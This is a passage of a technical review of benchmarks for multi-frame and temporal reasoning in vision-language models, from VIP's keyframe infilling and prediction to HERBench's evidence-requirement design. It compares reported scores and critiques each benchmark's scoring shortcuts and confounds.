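People can apply the same check to a whole benchmark. *FastBench* (2026) reports that annotators for another benchmark, FPS-Bench, found the lowest frame rate at which they could verify each answer. FastBench tests fast events, so it filters out questions that are answerable at a low frame rate. A keyframe test needs the opposite filter, one that keeps the questions people can still answer from the selected frames.

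## How does the VIP dataset turn keyframes into a reasoning test?

A keyframe test is fair only if its frames support the answers. VIP (Video Infilling and Prediction), a dataset Himakunthala and colleagues published in 2023, hides some of a video's keyframes and has a model describe them from the others, so it needs no written questions. It was the first full version of the idea that a few keyframes in order can test whether a model connects several moments.

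### Turning videos into descriptions

VIP takes its videos from YouTube-8M, a large collection of YouTube videos with topic labels. It includes fewer videos from topics where little changes on screen, such as weather. Its selection algorithm reduces each video to a few keyframes, and the dataset has about 1,500 test samples.

Each keyframe comes with two descriptions. One is a dense caption, a detailed paragraph that averages 114 tokens, compared with 4 to 15 in seven other video datasets. To produce it, LLaVA wrote a general caption, and the two object detectors from the selection algorithm, Detic and GRIT, listed and described the objects. These programs sometimes name things that aren't in the picture, so the team also collected confidence scores from Detic and GRIT. GPT-4 used a wiki description of the video's topic to list the objects to expect, then combined everything into one paragraph.

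The other description is much shorter. GPT-4 extracted it from the dense caption and sorted it into five labelled parts: focus, action, mood, objects and setting. The format imitates how a play script sets a scene.

Crowd workers rated how well each structured description matched its picture, and expert annotators corrected the ones the workers flagged. GPT-4 then revised the dense captions to agree with the corrected descriptions, and people checked the results again.

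### Infilling and prediction

Each VIP item hides a run of consecutive keyframes from a video, and the model has to describe them. In an infilling item, the model gets the n keyframes just before the run and the n just after it. In a prediction item, it gets only the n keyframes before the run. Infilling resembles training a language model to fill in masked words, and prediction resembles training it to continue a text.

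The difficulty depends on how many keyframes the model gets and how many it has to produce. Himakunthala and colleagues hid three keyframes in every experiment and varied the number given. "Infilling-1" gives one keyframe on each side of the gap and "Infilling-2" gives two. "Prediction-1", "Prediction-2" and "Prediction-3" give one, two or three earlier keyframes.

A gap of three makes the task multi-hop because the middle hidden keyframe has no visible neighbour, so a model has to describe it using what it has already inferred about the keyframes on either side. Longer gaps also allow more possibilities. If each keyframe could sensibly lead to three others, there would be 27 possible continuations of three keyframes. Infilling should be easier than prediction because the known ending rules out many of these continuations.

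### A fishing trip in five keyframes

The prompt for Infilling-1 contains a solved example to show the model what to do. These are the action and objects from each of its descriptions:

| Keyframe | Action | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1, given | Man standing and looking at river | Man, boat, fish food, river, trees, sky |
| 2, hidden | Man fishing with rod | Man, fishing rod, boat, river, trees |
| 3, hidden | Fish swimming | Fish, river |
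| 4, hidden | Man taking fish hook out of fish | Man, fish, boat, rod, river |
| 5, given | Man pushing fish back into water | Man, fish, river, trees, boat, rod |

At the start the man has no fish, and at the end he is putting one back, so he must have caught it in between. He also has to take out the hook before he can let the fish go. These two inferences give the second and fourth keyframes in the right order.

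The fifth keyframe alone supports much of this inference, since a man with a rod who releases a fish has almost certainly been fishing. The first keyframe shows that he hadn't caught anything yet. Without it, the second keyframe could just as well show him with a fish already on the line.

The third keyframe is harder to justify. Nothing in the two given keyframes suggests a picture of a fish swimming, and "Man pulling on the rod" would be at least as sensible an answer. It shares no words with "Fish swimming", so its action would get a ROUGE-L score of zero.

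### What the models scored

Himakunthala and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3 and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They prompted the models to "think frame by frame", a variation on "think step by step". They compared each answer with the dataset's description using ROUGE-L, BERTScore and SentenceBERT, and averaged the scores over the three keyframes.

Infilling-1 and Prediction-2 are the fairest pair to compare, because both give the model two keyframes. These are the scores for structured descriptions, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

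| Model | ROUGE-L, infilling | ROUGE-L, prediction | BERTScore, infilling | BERTScore, prediction | SentenceBERT, infilling | SentenceBERT, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.34 | 16.66 | 18.61 | 17.24 | 53.05 | 51.54 |
| GPT-3 | 17.83 | 17.20 | 18.20 | 17.24 | 52.95 | 51.81 |
| Vicuna | 17.37 | 16.59 | 17.67 | 16.68 | 52.19 | 50.96 |

Models scored higher on infilling than on prediction in all nine comparisons that used structured descriptions, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, but in only five of the nine that used dense captions. The VIP paper describes infilling as consistently easier and treats the exceptions as insignificant, but its results support that claim only for structured descriptions.

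More context helped a little. With structured descriptions, GPT-4's ROUGE-L score rose from 15.52 with one earlier keyframe to 16.66 with two and 17.14 with three. With one keyframe from before the gap and one from after, GPT-4 scored 17.34, so adding a later keyframe helped slightly more than adding a second earlier one.

The three models barely differed, with ROUGE-L scores on Infilling-1 within 0.5 points of each other. This is surprising because GPT-4 was much stronger than Vicuna on other tasks. When the team reworded the prompt in three ways, GPT-4's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the wording matters about as much as the choice of model. Either the task doesn't draw on the abilities that set these models apart, or the measures can't detect the difference.

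The measures also give conflicting results. GPT-4 scored higher on videos driven by social cues than on those driven by physical forces under ROUGE-L (18.68 against 17.70) and BERTScore (20.81 against 16.61), but lower under SentenceBERT (52.70 against 55.44).

### Why long captions score higher

Every model scored higher with dense captions than with structured descriptions, in every task and on all three measures. GPT-4's ROUGE-L score on Infilling-1 was 24.92 with dense captions and 17.34 with structured ones. Himakunthala and colleagues suggest that this comes from the filler words in full sentences.

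Shared filler words can raise ROUGE-L scores substantially. For example, "there is a man standing in the middle of a green field with a dog" and "there is a woman sitting in the corner of a dark room with a lamp" describe unrelated scenes. But each has 15 words, and they share nine in order ("there is a … in the … of a … with a"), so their ROUGE-L score is 60 out of 100. When they are shortened to "man, field, dog" and "woman, room, lamp", the score is zero.

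### How well would copying do?

Neighbouring keyframes often share people, objects and setting, so a model could get a decent score by repeating a description it was given. The VIP paper reports neither a baseline that does this nor a human score. Both would help readers interpret a ROUGE-L score of 17, because generated text has no chance level like the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option question.

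The fishing example gives a rough idea. Suppose a program copies the first keyframe's description into the second and third, and the fifth keyframe's into the fourth. The published averages show that VIP's overall score is the mean of the scores for the five parts, so the same calculation works here, counting only exact word matches. The last column has GPT-4's scores on Prediction-3, the task for which the team broke the results down by part:

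| Part of the description | Copying, fishing example | GPT-4, Prediction-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 33.3 | 13.12 |
| Action | 16.9 | 9.64 |
| Mood | 44.4 | 19.56 |
| Objects | 59.6 | 28.82 |
| Setting | 49.5 | 14.52 |
| Average | 40.8 | 17.14 |

One tidy example can't show what copying would score on the whole dataset, and the two columns come from different tasks, so the pattern is more informative than the totals. Action scores lowest and objects score highest in both columns, even though copying involves no reasoning. In the example, the man, the boat and the river stay in view while what he does keeps changing.

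The team concluded that language models are good at basic components such as objects but have trouble with dynamic ones such as actions. That may be true, but a model that mostly repeated its input would probably get similar scores.

Models that receive the video itself also do worse on actions. *Video-CoE* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used AVEP, a benchmark that scores the predicted verb separately from the people and things involved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the verb right 5.7% of the time. For the participants, it scored 50.0 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. Here too, the participants have often already appeared in the video, while the next action hasn't.

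### Descriptions instead of pictures

The VIP experiments gave language models written descriptions of the keyframes instead of the images, because the team judged that the vision-language models available at the time, such as OpenFlamingo and Otter, couldn't readily take several images at once. The results therefore measure how well a model continues a story in text.

Text can make a visual task easier or harder, and *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, the model had to choose what happens just before or after a given action in a video. It was right 73.9% of the time when the four options were written action labels, but only 30.0% when they were sequences of frames. People also got only 44% right with the frames.

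In the other task, the model sees the start of a simulation in which stacked blocks may fall, and picks the frames that come next. Gemini scored 69.6% when the options were frames, but 45.1% when GPT-5.4 turned the same options into captions. A caption of falling blocks leaves out the positions that matter, whereas an action label tells the model what it would otherwise have to recognise.

VIP's descriptions probably make the task easier by naming the objects and actions, so the model doesn't have to recognize them, but harder by dropping details that might show how one keyframe led to the next. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a vision-language model would do with the pictures.

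### Choosing among written options

Current models accept many images at once, so later tests can give them the video directly. Most of these tests also replace free descriptions with multiple-choice questions. This solves the problem of a question having several sensible answers, as long as the correct option is clearly better than the others.

Two tasks in *Black Swan* (2024) closely resemble the two VIP tasks. They use 1,655 short clips of accidents, pranks and other surprises. In the "Forecaster" task, a model sees the beginning of a clip and predicts what happens next. In the "Detective" task, it sees the beginning and the end and infers what happened in the middle.

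The wrong options for Detective are guesses that annotators made and then ruled out. An annotator watched the beginning of a video, wrote three guesses about what would follow, then watched the end and marked which guesses it ruled out. The ruled-out guesses fit the beginning but not the end, so a model that uses only the beginning has little basis for rejecting them. GPT-4o answered 65.1% of these three-option questions correctly, against 90.0% for a person. About a quarter of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions had too few ruled-out guesses and needed an option that a language model adapted from a caption of the beginning, which makes the design weaker for those questions.

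*Fostering Video Reasoning via Next-Event Prediction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FutureBench, a set of 1,056 multiple-choice questions. The model is given the first part of a video and a text description of its ending, and chooses the events that connect the two. A question may leave out one event, two or three in a row, or several with a known event between them. Because the ending is given, the task is closer to VIP's infilling task than to its prediction task, though Wang and colleagues call all of it prediction.

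GPT-4 wrote the questions from text annotations, and people removed those answerable from a single frame. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 32.0% from the text alone. Su and colleagues later ran other models with 32 frames of video. GPT-5 scored 57.9%, GPT-4o 59.0% and Qwen3-VL-30B 66.9%, so the video helps, but the models still have a lot of room to improve.

Removing more events doesn't reliably make these multiple-choice questions harder. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 65.3% with one missing event and 70.5% with two. A model that writes its own answer has to get every step right, but a model choosing between chains of events can reject a chain as soon as one step looks wrong, and each added step gives it another chance to do so. The number of missing events is therefore a less reliable measure of difficulty for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones.

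Models can also use the answer options as a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar questions with reinforcement learning, its score on questions with one missing event rose from 56.1% to 83.8%, but in some cases it had learned to pick options whose wording resembled the question. Su and colleagues describe a related pattern in models without this training, which tend to summarise the video loosely, go through the options and pick the one that seems most relevant. They also analysed attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the output, and found far less attention on the video than on the text.

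Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the wrong options harder to dismiss in *FutureOmni*. Their 1,034 questions ask what will happen next in videos with sound. Some wrong options are events from earlier in the same video, and others are the cause of the latest event instead of its effect. A model that picks whatever it recognises from the video will choose these. Other wrong options fit only the picture or only the sound.

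Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 64.8%. It scored only 40.8% on the shortest videos, where the other models that process sound were also weakest. Chen and colleagues suggest that short videos give too little history for a forecast, which fits VIP's small gains from extra context. But short and long videos can differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

### Choosing the missing clip

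When answer options are written, a model may choose one from language patterns alone. *TempCloze* avoids this by making every option a video clip. It cuts out the middle of each of its 1,521 videos, between 20% and 40% of the video, and models pick the missing part from four candidate clips.

Each video appears in three versions with different wrong candidates. One version tests whether the model can identify the missing event, using wrong clips from elsewhere in the video. Another tests timing, using clips that start too early, start too late or extend too far at both ends. The third tests how the event unfolds, using the right stretch of video played backward, cut up and rearranged, or with a short piece repeated. Random guessing scores 25% on all three.

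| | Which event | When it happens | How it unfolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.8, with reasoning | 95.1% | 76.9% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 37.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.5% | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.1% | 15.1% | 45.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The best model performed close to human level except on timing. When the version of Seed1.8 without reasoning got the timing wrong, 75% of the time it chose the clip that started too early and ended too late. That clip contains the whole missing event, so the model had found the right moment but missed its exact boundaries. This error is much finer than those VIP could detect.

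When Seed1.8 saw only the middle frame of each clip, its average score without reasoning fell from 83.4% to 17.3%. Part of this drop follows from the design, because a clip and its reversed copy have the same middle frame, as do the correct clip and the one that runs over equally at both ends. The result is cleaner for questions about which event is missing, where the score fell from 96.3% to 38.7%. That is still above chance, so one frame from each clip is sometimes enough but usually isn't.

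Further tests on the 150 hardest items complicate VIP's finding that context on both sides helps. Seed1.6, an older model, scored 82% on how events unfold when given both the beginning and the end, 80% with only the beginning and 46% with only the end. The four models in these tests often did about as well with the beginning alone as with both. Scores on timing even fell for all four as the visible part grew from single frames next to the gap to the full clips.

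Chakraborty and colleagues turn prediction into a visual task with falling blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best by a wide margin, Qwen3-VL-32B came second with 41.8%, and most of the other models scored near chance. People scored 80% on a sample. The wrong options are the true future played backward, the opening frames played backward, and a scrambled sequence. Since only the correct option runs forward in order, a model that recognises natural motion might find it without using the opening frames. The task would then test recognition of natural motion rather than prediction.

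### Letting another model grade the answer

Some later tests use free-form answers, as VIP did, but score them differently. *Black Swan* collects three reference answers for each open question in its Forecaster and Detective tasks, and each model gives three answers of its own. One measure uses CLIP embeddings to find the closest match between any answer and any reference, so a model gets credit for matching any one of the references. The other has a language model rate the similarity of all nine answer-reference pairs and averages the ratings.

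Neither measure rewards a model for predicting several different events. If the three references describe different events, a model that predicts all three gets three good matches out of nine, the same as a model that repeats one of them three times.

Su and colleagues removed the options from prediction questions and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B pick the best of five competing answers. A version of Qwen2.5-VL trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won 5.4% of the time, while the model without that training won 16.2%. On FutureBench's multiple-choice questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model did better, scoring 67.3% against 52.9%. Training on options apparently taught the model to choose well but not to make better predictions of its own.

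However, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, may have been biased, because it wrote reasoning examples used to train the winner (38.1%). Su and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's familiarity with the style of these examples probably explains why the winner beat their other model, which does better on multiple-choice questions.

*TwiFF (Think With Future Frames)* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge the real outcome. It has 1,078 open questions, about 16% of them predictions, and GPT-5.1 rates a model's reasoning and its answer from 0 to 5 against what happened in the video. People removed questions that were too open-ended, which reduces the risk of penalising a sensible answer that doesn't match the outcome. But the model receives only the first frame, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can connect several frames.

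*Imagine Before You Predict* (2026) reports results on both FutureBench and this benchmark. Using both makes sense because a model can't exploit answer options on open questions. The best version of the paper's model averaged 3.04 out of 5 on the open questions.

Removing the answer options also shows how uncertain prediction is. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes a 300-question test about what a person at home will do next. The original model refused to answer most of the questions. After training on a small set of examples that included 147 reasonable guesses, it answered, and about a third of its guesses named the action that followed. Some of the others may have been just as reasonable, because a person in a kitchen could sensibly do several things next.

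## What have tests on ordered image sequences found?

The VIP experiments used written descriptions of keyframes, so their results can't show whether a model follows the order of pictures. Later tests give a vision-language model the pictures themselves in sequence, but not all of them test order. A simple check is to shuffle the pictures, update references such as "the first image" in the question, and see whether the correct answer changes. If it doesn't, the question doesn't test order.

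### Describing what happens: Mementos

*Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early test with 4,761 sequences, of which 3,505 come from everyday videos, 1,101 show robot arms at work and 155 come from wordless comics. Most sequences have 4 to 14 images. The model writes a paragraph about what happens in each one.

GPT-4 then extracts the words for objects and for behaviors (what the objects or people do) from the model's paragraph and from a human reference. A table of synonyms merges pairs such as "lift up" and "pick up". Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model also used. The table gives F1 scores, which also penalize words that aren't in the reference, for the two commercial models of the time:

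| Sequences | GPT-4V, objects | GPT-4V, behaviors | Gemini, objects | Gemini, behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 53.5 | 33.6 | 37.1 | 21.6 |
| Robots | 63.0 | 34.0 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Comics | 41.7 | 18.1 | 38.5 | 16.3 |

GPT-4V was the best model overall, but both models were much better at naming objects than at naming what the objects did. Behavior scores were lowest on the comics, which are the closest to keyframes because an artist chose each panel to carry the story. The comics' drawing style also differs from that of the other sequences, so the storytelling alone may not explain the low scores.

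Wang and colleagues identify three causes of invented behaviors. The first is misidentifying an object. For example, a model that mistook a scene for a tennis court went on to describe someone playing tennis. The second is describing what usually happens instead of what the images show. When a robot arm opened a drawer by the drawer's side, GPT-4V wrote that the arm grasped the handle. The third is a "snowball" effect, in which early errors lead to later ones. Their evidence for this effect is that recall fell as sequences contained more events. But a longer story also has more words to match, so recall could fall even if the mistakes were independent.

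Mementos shows models ordered pictures, but its scoring doesn't check whether they got the order right, which is a bigger weakness in a test of order. If the reference is "a man enters, sits down and drinks" and a model writes that he drinks, sits down and enters, all three behaviors match and the model gets a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues also joined the frames of each sequence into one large picture. On everyday sequences, GPT-4V's behavior score dropped from 33.6 to 24.0 and its object score from 53.5 to 38.0. The lower object score suggests that the large picture lost detail, so the comparison is weak evidence about order. All nine models in the study date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

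### Choosing the next step: VisChainBench

A newer benchmark, *VisChainBench* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can carry information from one step to the next. It has 1,457 tasks, built from about 20,000 images, on subjects such as daily chores and repairs. Each task has up to 27 images and six rounds of questions. In each round, the model chooses one of several pictures, and later rounds build on earlier choices. To make tea, for example, a model might have to pick the picture of a clean cup, then the kettle, then the tea leaves.

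The tasks come in three formats with progressively less text. In the first, each round has a written question averaging 11 words. The second has a single round, and the model has to work out both the task and the question from pictures. The third has several rounds of pictures-only questions.

A language model wrote the tasks, and another model searched the web for matching images. Six annotators with graduate training then checked the results. This table gives the share of questions that models answered correctly and the share of tasks they finished without a mistake:

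| Model | Written questions: right | Written questions: tasks finished | Pictures only, one round | Pictures only, several rounds: right | Pictures only, several rounds: tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 31.6% | 71.7% | 75.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.4% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 57.9% | 12.0% |
| InternVL3-14B | 65.7% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 57.7% | 10.0% |

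The overall scores in the paper don't match the averages of the three formats, so the separate scores are a safer guide.

Models finish whole tasks much less often than they answer single questions correctly, mostly because finishing a task requires getting every question right. A model that gets 82% of questions right, with independent errors, would finish 55% of three-question tasks and 45% of four-question tasks. The tasks with written questions average about three questions each, so Gemini's 46.1% completion rate is only somewhat below the expected 55%. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that models have special trouble linking the steps.

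Commercial and open models differed most in the single-round format without text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored nearly as high as GPT-4o when it had a written question, but 46 points lower than GPT-4o when it had to infer the question from pictures. Some of the weaker models made more basic errors. LLaVA-NeXT often chose the right picture but answered in the wrong format, other models asked for more information instead of answering, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B described things that weren't in the images.

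VisChainBench depends on order differently from a video. Its images come from web searches, so the cup in the first round may be a different cup from the one in the third. The test requires knowledge of how people make tea and keeping track of how far the task has got, but it doesn't require following one cup through time.

### Sets of pictures that look like sequences

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLM2-Bench*, tested whether models can link the same object or person across pictures. The benchmark has 3,060 questions in nine tasks. GPT-4o averaged 60.4% and people 95.2%, a gap of 34.8 points. The shuffle test shows that most of the tasks don't need order:

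| Task | GPT-4o | People | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: what is the same in two versions of a picture? | 37.5% | 95.1% | No |
| Tracking: how did one detail change between the two? | 39.3% | 98.1% | Yes, since swapping the pictures turns "added" into "removed" |
| Comparison: is this the same object? | 74.2% | 96.0% | No |
| Comparison: is this the same person? | 50.0% | 97.1% | No |
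| Counting different objects | 80.6% | 94.2% | No |
| Counting different people | 90.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Grouping pictures of one object | 57.5% | 91.9% | No |
| Grouping pictures of one person | 47.0% | 91.2% | No |
| Describing who appears in a video | 66.8% | 100% | Partly, since one person may leave and return |

The matching and tracking tasks use paired true-or-false statements, and a model has to judge both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points above that. Trouble with image order can't explain its low tracking score, because it did just as badly at matching, which doesn't depend on order.

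These tasks still matter for keyframe sequences, because a model that can't recognize the same object twice can't follow it from one keyframe to the next. The video task, which comes closest to testing this, shows one person, then a similar-looking person, and sometimes the first person again. GPT-4o's typical errors were to miss the change of person or to describe a returning person as someone new.

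*MedFrameQA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a medical test that looks even more like a sequence. Each of its 2,851 multiple-choice questions comes with two to five frames from one medical teaching video. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the narration, with instructions to refer to the images in order, using phrases such as "in the first image" and "in the third image".

Those references require a model to find the third image, but the questions don't usually depend on time. The frames follow the order of a lecture, which may compare two scans of different kinds or two views of one organ. If someone shuffled the images and renumbered the references, most answers would presumably stay the same. A question about how a tumour changed between two scans would be an exception. In this report's terms, most of the questions are multi-hop.

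Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by o3 at 50.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 49.7%. The models often ignored important findings, combined evidence from several images incorrectly, or carried an early mistake through the rest of their reasoning.

Part of the difficulty comes from how Yu and colleagues selected the questions. They say they discarded every question that GPT-4 Turbo, o1 or GPT-4o answered correctly, but GPT-4o still scored 45.7% on the rest, when it should have scored close to zero. Either its answers vary a great deal between runs or the filter was looser than described.

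### Temporal questions for small models

*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on temporal reasoning and eight other skills. The temporal questions include which object disappeared between two frames and what a person will probably do next. Most models scored around 60% or lower on them, making temporal reasoning one of the hardest tasks. Many models scored over 90% on recognizing an action in a single image.

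The comparison may exaggerate how poorly the models reason about time, because the benchmark joins the frames into one composite image. The model has to infer the frames' order from the layout, and it sees each frame in less detail. The Mementos results for GPT-4V suggest that using a composite image can by itself lower scores by many points.

The scoring method also made a large difference. The Idefics models did only moderately well when they had to write an answer. Dogan and colleagues also measured which answer option's text each model gave the highest probability. On this measure, Idefics2-8B exceeded 95% when its prompt included eight similar solved examples. The model may have represented the right answer internally but failed to write it. It may also have learned from the solved examples what correct options tend to look like, without using the pictures much.

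### Swapping two steps of a recipe

Unlike these tests, *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026) directly compares correct sequences of recipe pictures with the same pictures in the wrong order. It studies models as judges because developers of image generators increasingly use vision-language models to rate generated picture stories.

One test uses 100 cooking sequences, which average 4.7 pictures, and six altered versions of each. Three versions replace one, two or three pictures with images from other recipes. The other three keep all the pictures but swap two neighbouring steps, swap two distant steps or shuffle the whole sequence. The judge gets the written steps, the correct sequence and one altered version, and has to say which sequence follows the steps better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

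These are results for two models with 7 billion parameters, using the prompt layout that suited them best:

| Judge | Foreign pictures | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 66% | 19% |
| LLaVA-Critic, with an explanation | 77% | 49% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72% | 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, with an explanation | 74% | 56% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, after training on such pairs | 82% | 62% |

Each column covers 300 pairs, so 55% could easily be luck. The 62% after training is above chance but still 20 points lower than the score for foreign pictures. A judge can spot a picture of a cake in a fried chicken recipe without following the steps, but it has to connect pictures to steps to notice that the chicken was fried before it was breaded.

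LLaVA-Critic's score of 19% is too far below 50% to come from guessing. Most likely, the model often failed to name either sequence and the scoring counted those answers as wrong.

Unanswered questions also complicate the results for larger models. Gemma-4-31B was right on 91% of the pairs it answered across all seven prompt layouts, but it gave no usable answer in 1,622 of 4,200 cases. Its score would be 56% if those cases counted as errors, or about 75% if they were replaced with random guesses. Even 56% is above the 45% that LLaVA-OneVision averaged across the same layouts, so size seems to help.

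Qwen3.6-27B scored 83% on the pairs it answered in its best layout. In each of four other layouts, it got exactly 294 of 600 right (49%), which suggests that it gave the same letter every time, whatever the pictures showed.

### Does the judge follow the recipe or the position?

Ianaro and colleagues also tested whether an error's position affected how often judges caught it. Averaged over layouts, the trained LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was 70% when the foreign picture came first and 51% to 55% when it came anywhere else. For swapped steps, accuracy instead rose from 41% when the first two pictures were swapped to 53% when the fifth and sixth were swapped.

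A judge that followed the recipe should catch an error about equally well wherever it falls, so position clearly influenced these judgments, though not in a stable pattern. In the best layout, the same model scored highest when the foreign picture came second (76%) and lowest when it came sixth (35%).

A separate test removed the recipe text. Each model got four historical images in scrambled order, labelled A to D, and had to sort them by date. Random guessing gets one sequence in 24 right. Of ten sequences, Gemma-4-31B sorted seven correctly, Qwen3.6-27B three, LLaVA-Critic one and LLaVA-OneVision none. LLaVA-Critic answered D-C-B-A for eight of the ten, which is strong evidence that it relied on the labels.

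This test measures a different skill from the recipe test. A model can correctly identify image B as second in its input but fail to place the event it shows first. Sorting the images requires historical knowledge, so a failure doesn't necessarily reflect trouble with time. HERBench, a benchmark of questions that need several pieces of evidence, also has an ordering task.

### How a model keeps track of order

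A language model combines information from its tokens through attention. Each token produces a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can draw on has a list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more that token contributes to a sum. Because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, "cat, cup, broken cup" and "broken cup, cup, cat" could give the same total unless the tokens carry some mark of position.

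Many models mark position by rotation, a method called rotary position embedding. Take just two numbers from the query and two from the key, and picture each pair as an arrow. The model turns each arrow by an angle θ for every step of position. If the arrows start at angles a and b and the tokens stand at positions m and n, their match is proportional to:

cos(a − b + (m − n)θ)

The match now depends on how far apart the tokens are. If θ is 30° and a − b is −30°, a frame one step before the question has a match of cos(0°), or 1, while the same frame three steps before has a match of cos(60°), or 0.5. Swapping the first and last of three frames therefore changes how much each contributes. Real models use many such pairs with different angles, and video models often have separate position numbers for time, height and width.

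The causal mask is a second source of information about frame order, because it lets each token draw only on earlier ones. The second frame's features can include information from the first, but not the reverse.

Han and colleagues found that some vision encoders barely capture the order of images and that the network connecting the encoder to the language model can scramble it. Even when information about order reaches the language model intact, the model may make little use of it if its training rarely rewarded doing so.

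Ianaro and colleagues attribute the problem to the mechanism itself. They argue that the causal mask makes later tokens resemble the first one as a network gets deeper, which would favor early images, and that rotation weakens links between distant tokens, which would favor late ones. Their results on image position partly fit this account, but the pattern changed with the layout, and they didn't test whether the effects disappeared when the mask or rotation was changed. Gemma's much better results also suggest that the design doesn't make the problem inevitable. Ianaro and colleagues also accept that increasing model size improves accuracy.

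Changing the marks directly gives clearer evidence. The experiment described earlier, which reversed the frames but left their position numbers unchanged, suggests that Molmo2-8B relied more on the numbers, while Qwen3-VL-8B relied more on the order in which the frames arrived.

### Do frame numbers or written reasoning help?

A tester can also write a number on each picture or in the text before it. The order is then part of the content, so the model could still follow it even if it doesn't use its internal marks. The numbers also let the model refer to a particular frame.

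Visible labels aren't enough on their own. Lyu and colleagues numbered each picture a model could choose in its corner, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B still finished only about 1% of the multi-round tasks. Labels can also become a shortcut. LLaVA-Critic, for example, repeatedly answered D-C-B-A.

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers had mixed results. On the everyday tasks in VisChainBench, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 66.6% to 73.5% on written questions and from 64.6% to 70.8% on multi-round pictures-only tasks. The share of pictures-only tasks the model finished rose from 10.0% to 24.2%. On single-round pictures-only questions, its score fell from 22.9% to 22.4%. Writing out the steps probably helps a model remember its earlier choices, which matters less when a task has only one round.

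Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning usually helped models compare two versions of a picture but didn't help them recognize people, whose faces are hard to describe in words. Dogan and colleagues found that adding worked reasoning to the examples often lowered small models' scores, including on temporal questions.

LLaVA-OneVision barely improved at judging recipe order, going from 55% to 56%. Reasoning can't help a model that hasn't picked up the difference between two orders. LLaVA-Critic rose from 19% to 49%, which only brought it up to the level of guessing.

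## How can a question be built so that it needs several frames, and where do models then fail?

Tests on picture sequences often don't show whether a question needs all of its pictures. They also often leave unclear whether a model that answers wrongly lacked the evidence or had it and couldn't combine it. *HERBench* (Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues, 2025) tried to settle both points with 26,806 multiple-choice questions about 336 videos. The videos are movie trailers, first-person kitchen recordings and footage of people walking through public places, and average 6.6 minutes. Each question has five options, so chance is 20%.

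HERBench defines a question's evidential requirement as the smallest number of distinct pieces of visual evidence needed to answer it. "What lies on the floor?" has an evidential requirement of one. Every HERBench question is meant to need at least three, from separate parts of the video. The evidence for a question spans 101 seconds on average.

### Naming a person by one moment and asking about another

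For questions about people, Ben-Ami and colleagues use one program to detect everyone in each frame and another to link the detections into tracks, each following one person through the video. They keep the six to ten tracks per video that score highest on criteria such as time in view and unusual appearance.

GPT-4o then writes two descriptions from cropped pictures of the person. The "A-card" uses pictures from the first and last fifths of the track and describes only appearance. The "B-card" uses the middle three fifths and describes only the person's path and behavior. A question identifies the person by the A-card description and asks about something on the B-card. For example, if the A-card describes a woman in a yellow raincoat with a gray backpack and the B-card describes her meeting a man with a dog, the question would be "Who joins the woman in the yellow raincoat with the gray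 backpack?"

To stop one card from giving away the other, the team limits their overlap to 0.15. Overlap is the number of words the cards share divided by the number of different words across the two cards. If each card has 40 different words and they share 10, the overlap is 10/70, or 0.14.

This check separates the cards' texts better than the pictures behind them. The woman is probably still wearing the raincoat when she meets the man, so one frame of the meeting could show both who she is and who joins her. The two pictures can also be as little as 30 frames apart, which is one second of ordinary video. A question like this needs several frames only if part of her description, such as the backpack, is not visible in the frame of the meeting.

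The tracking software also makes mistakes. The chosen pair of programs scored 53.2 out of 100 on a set of dance videos, on a measure of how consistently software gives the same person the same identity. To allow for these errors, questions that ask how many people there are offer ranges as options, and the correct range extends about 40% either side of the true count.

### Removing questions that text alone can answer

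The team had four text-only models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answer every question without the video. They discarded the questions that at least three models got right, which were about 10% of the total. If four models guessed independently, at least three would be right on only 2.7% of questions, so most of the discarded questions could probably be answered from the text alone.

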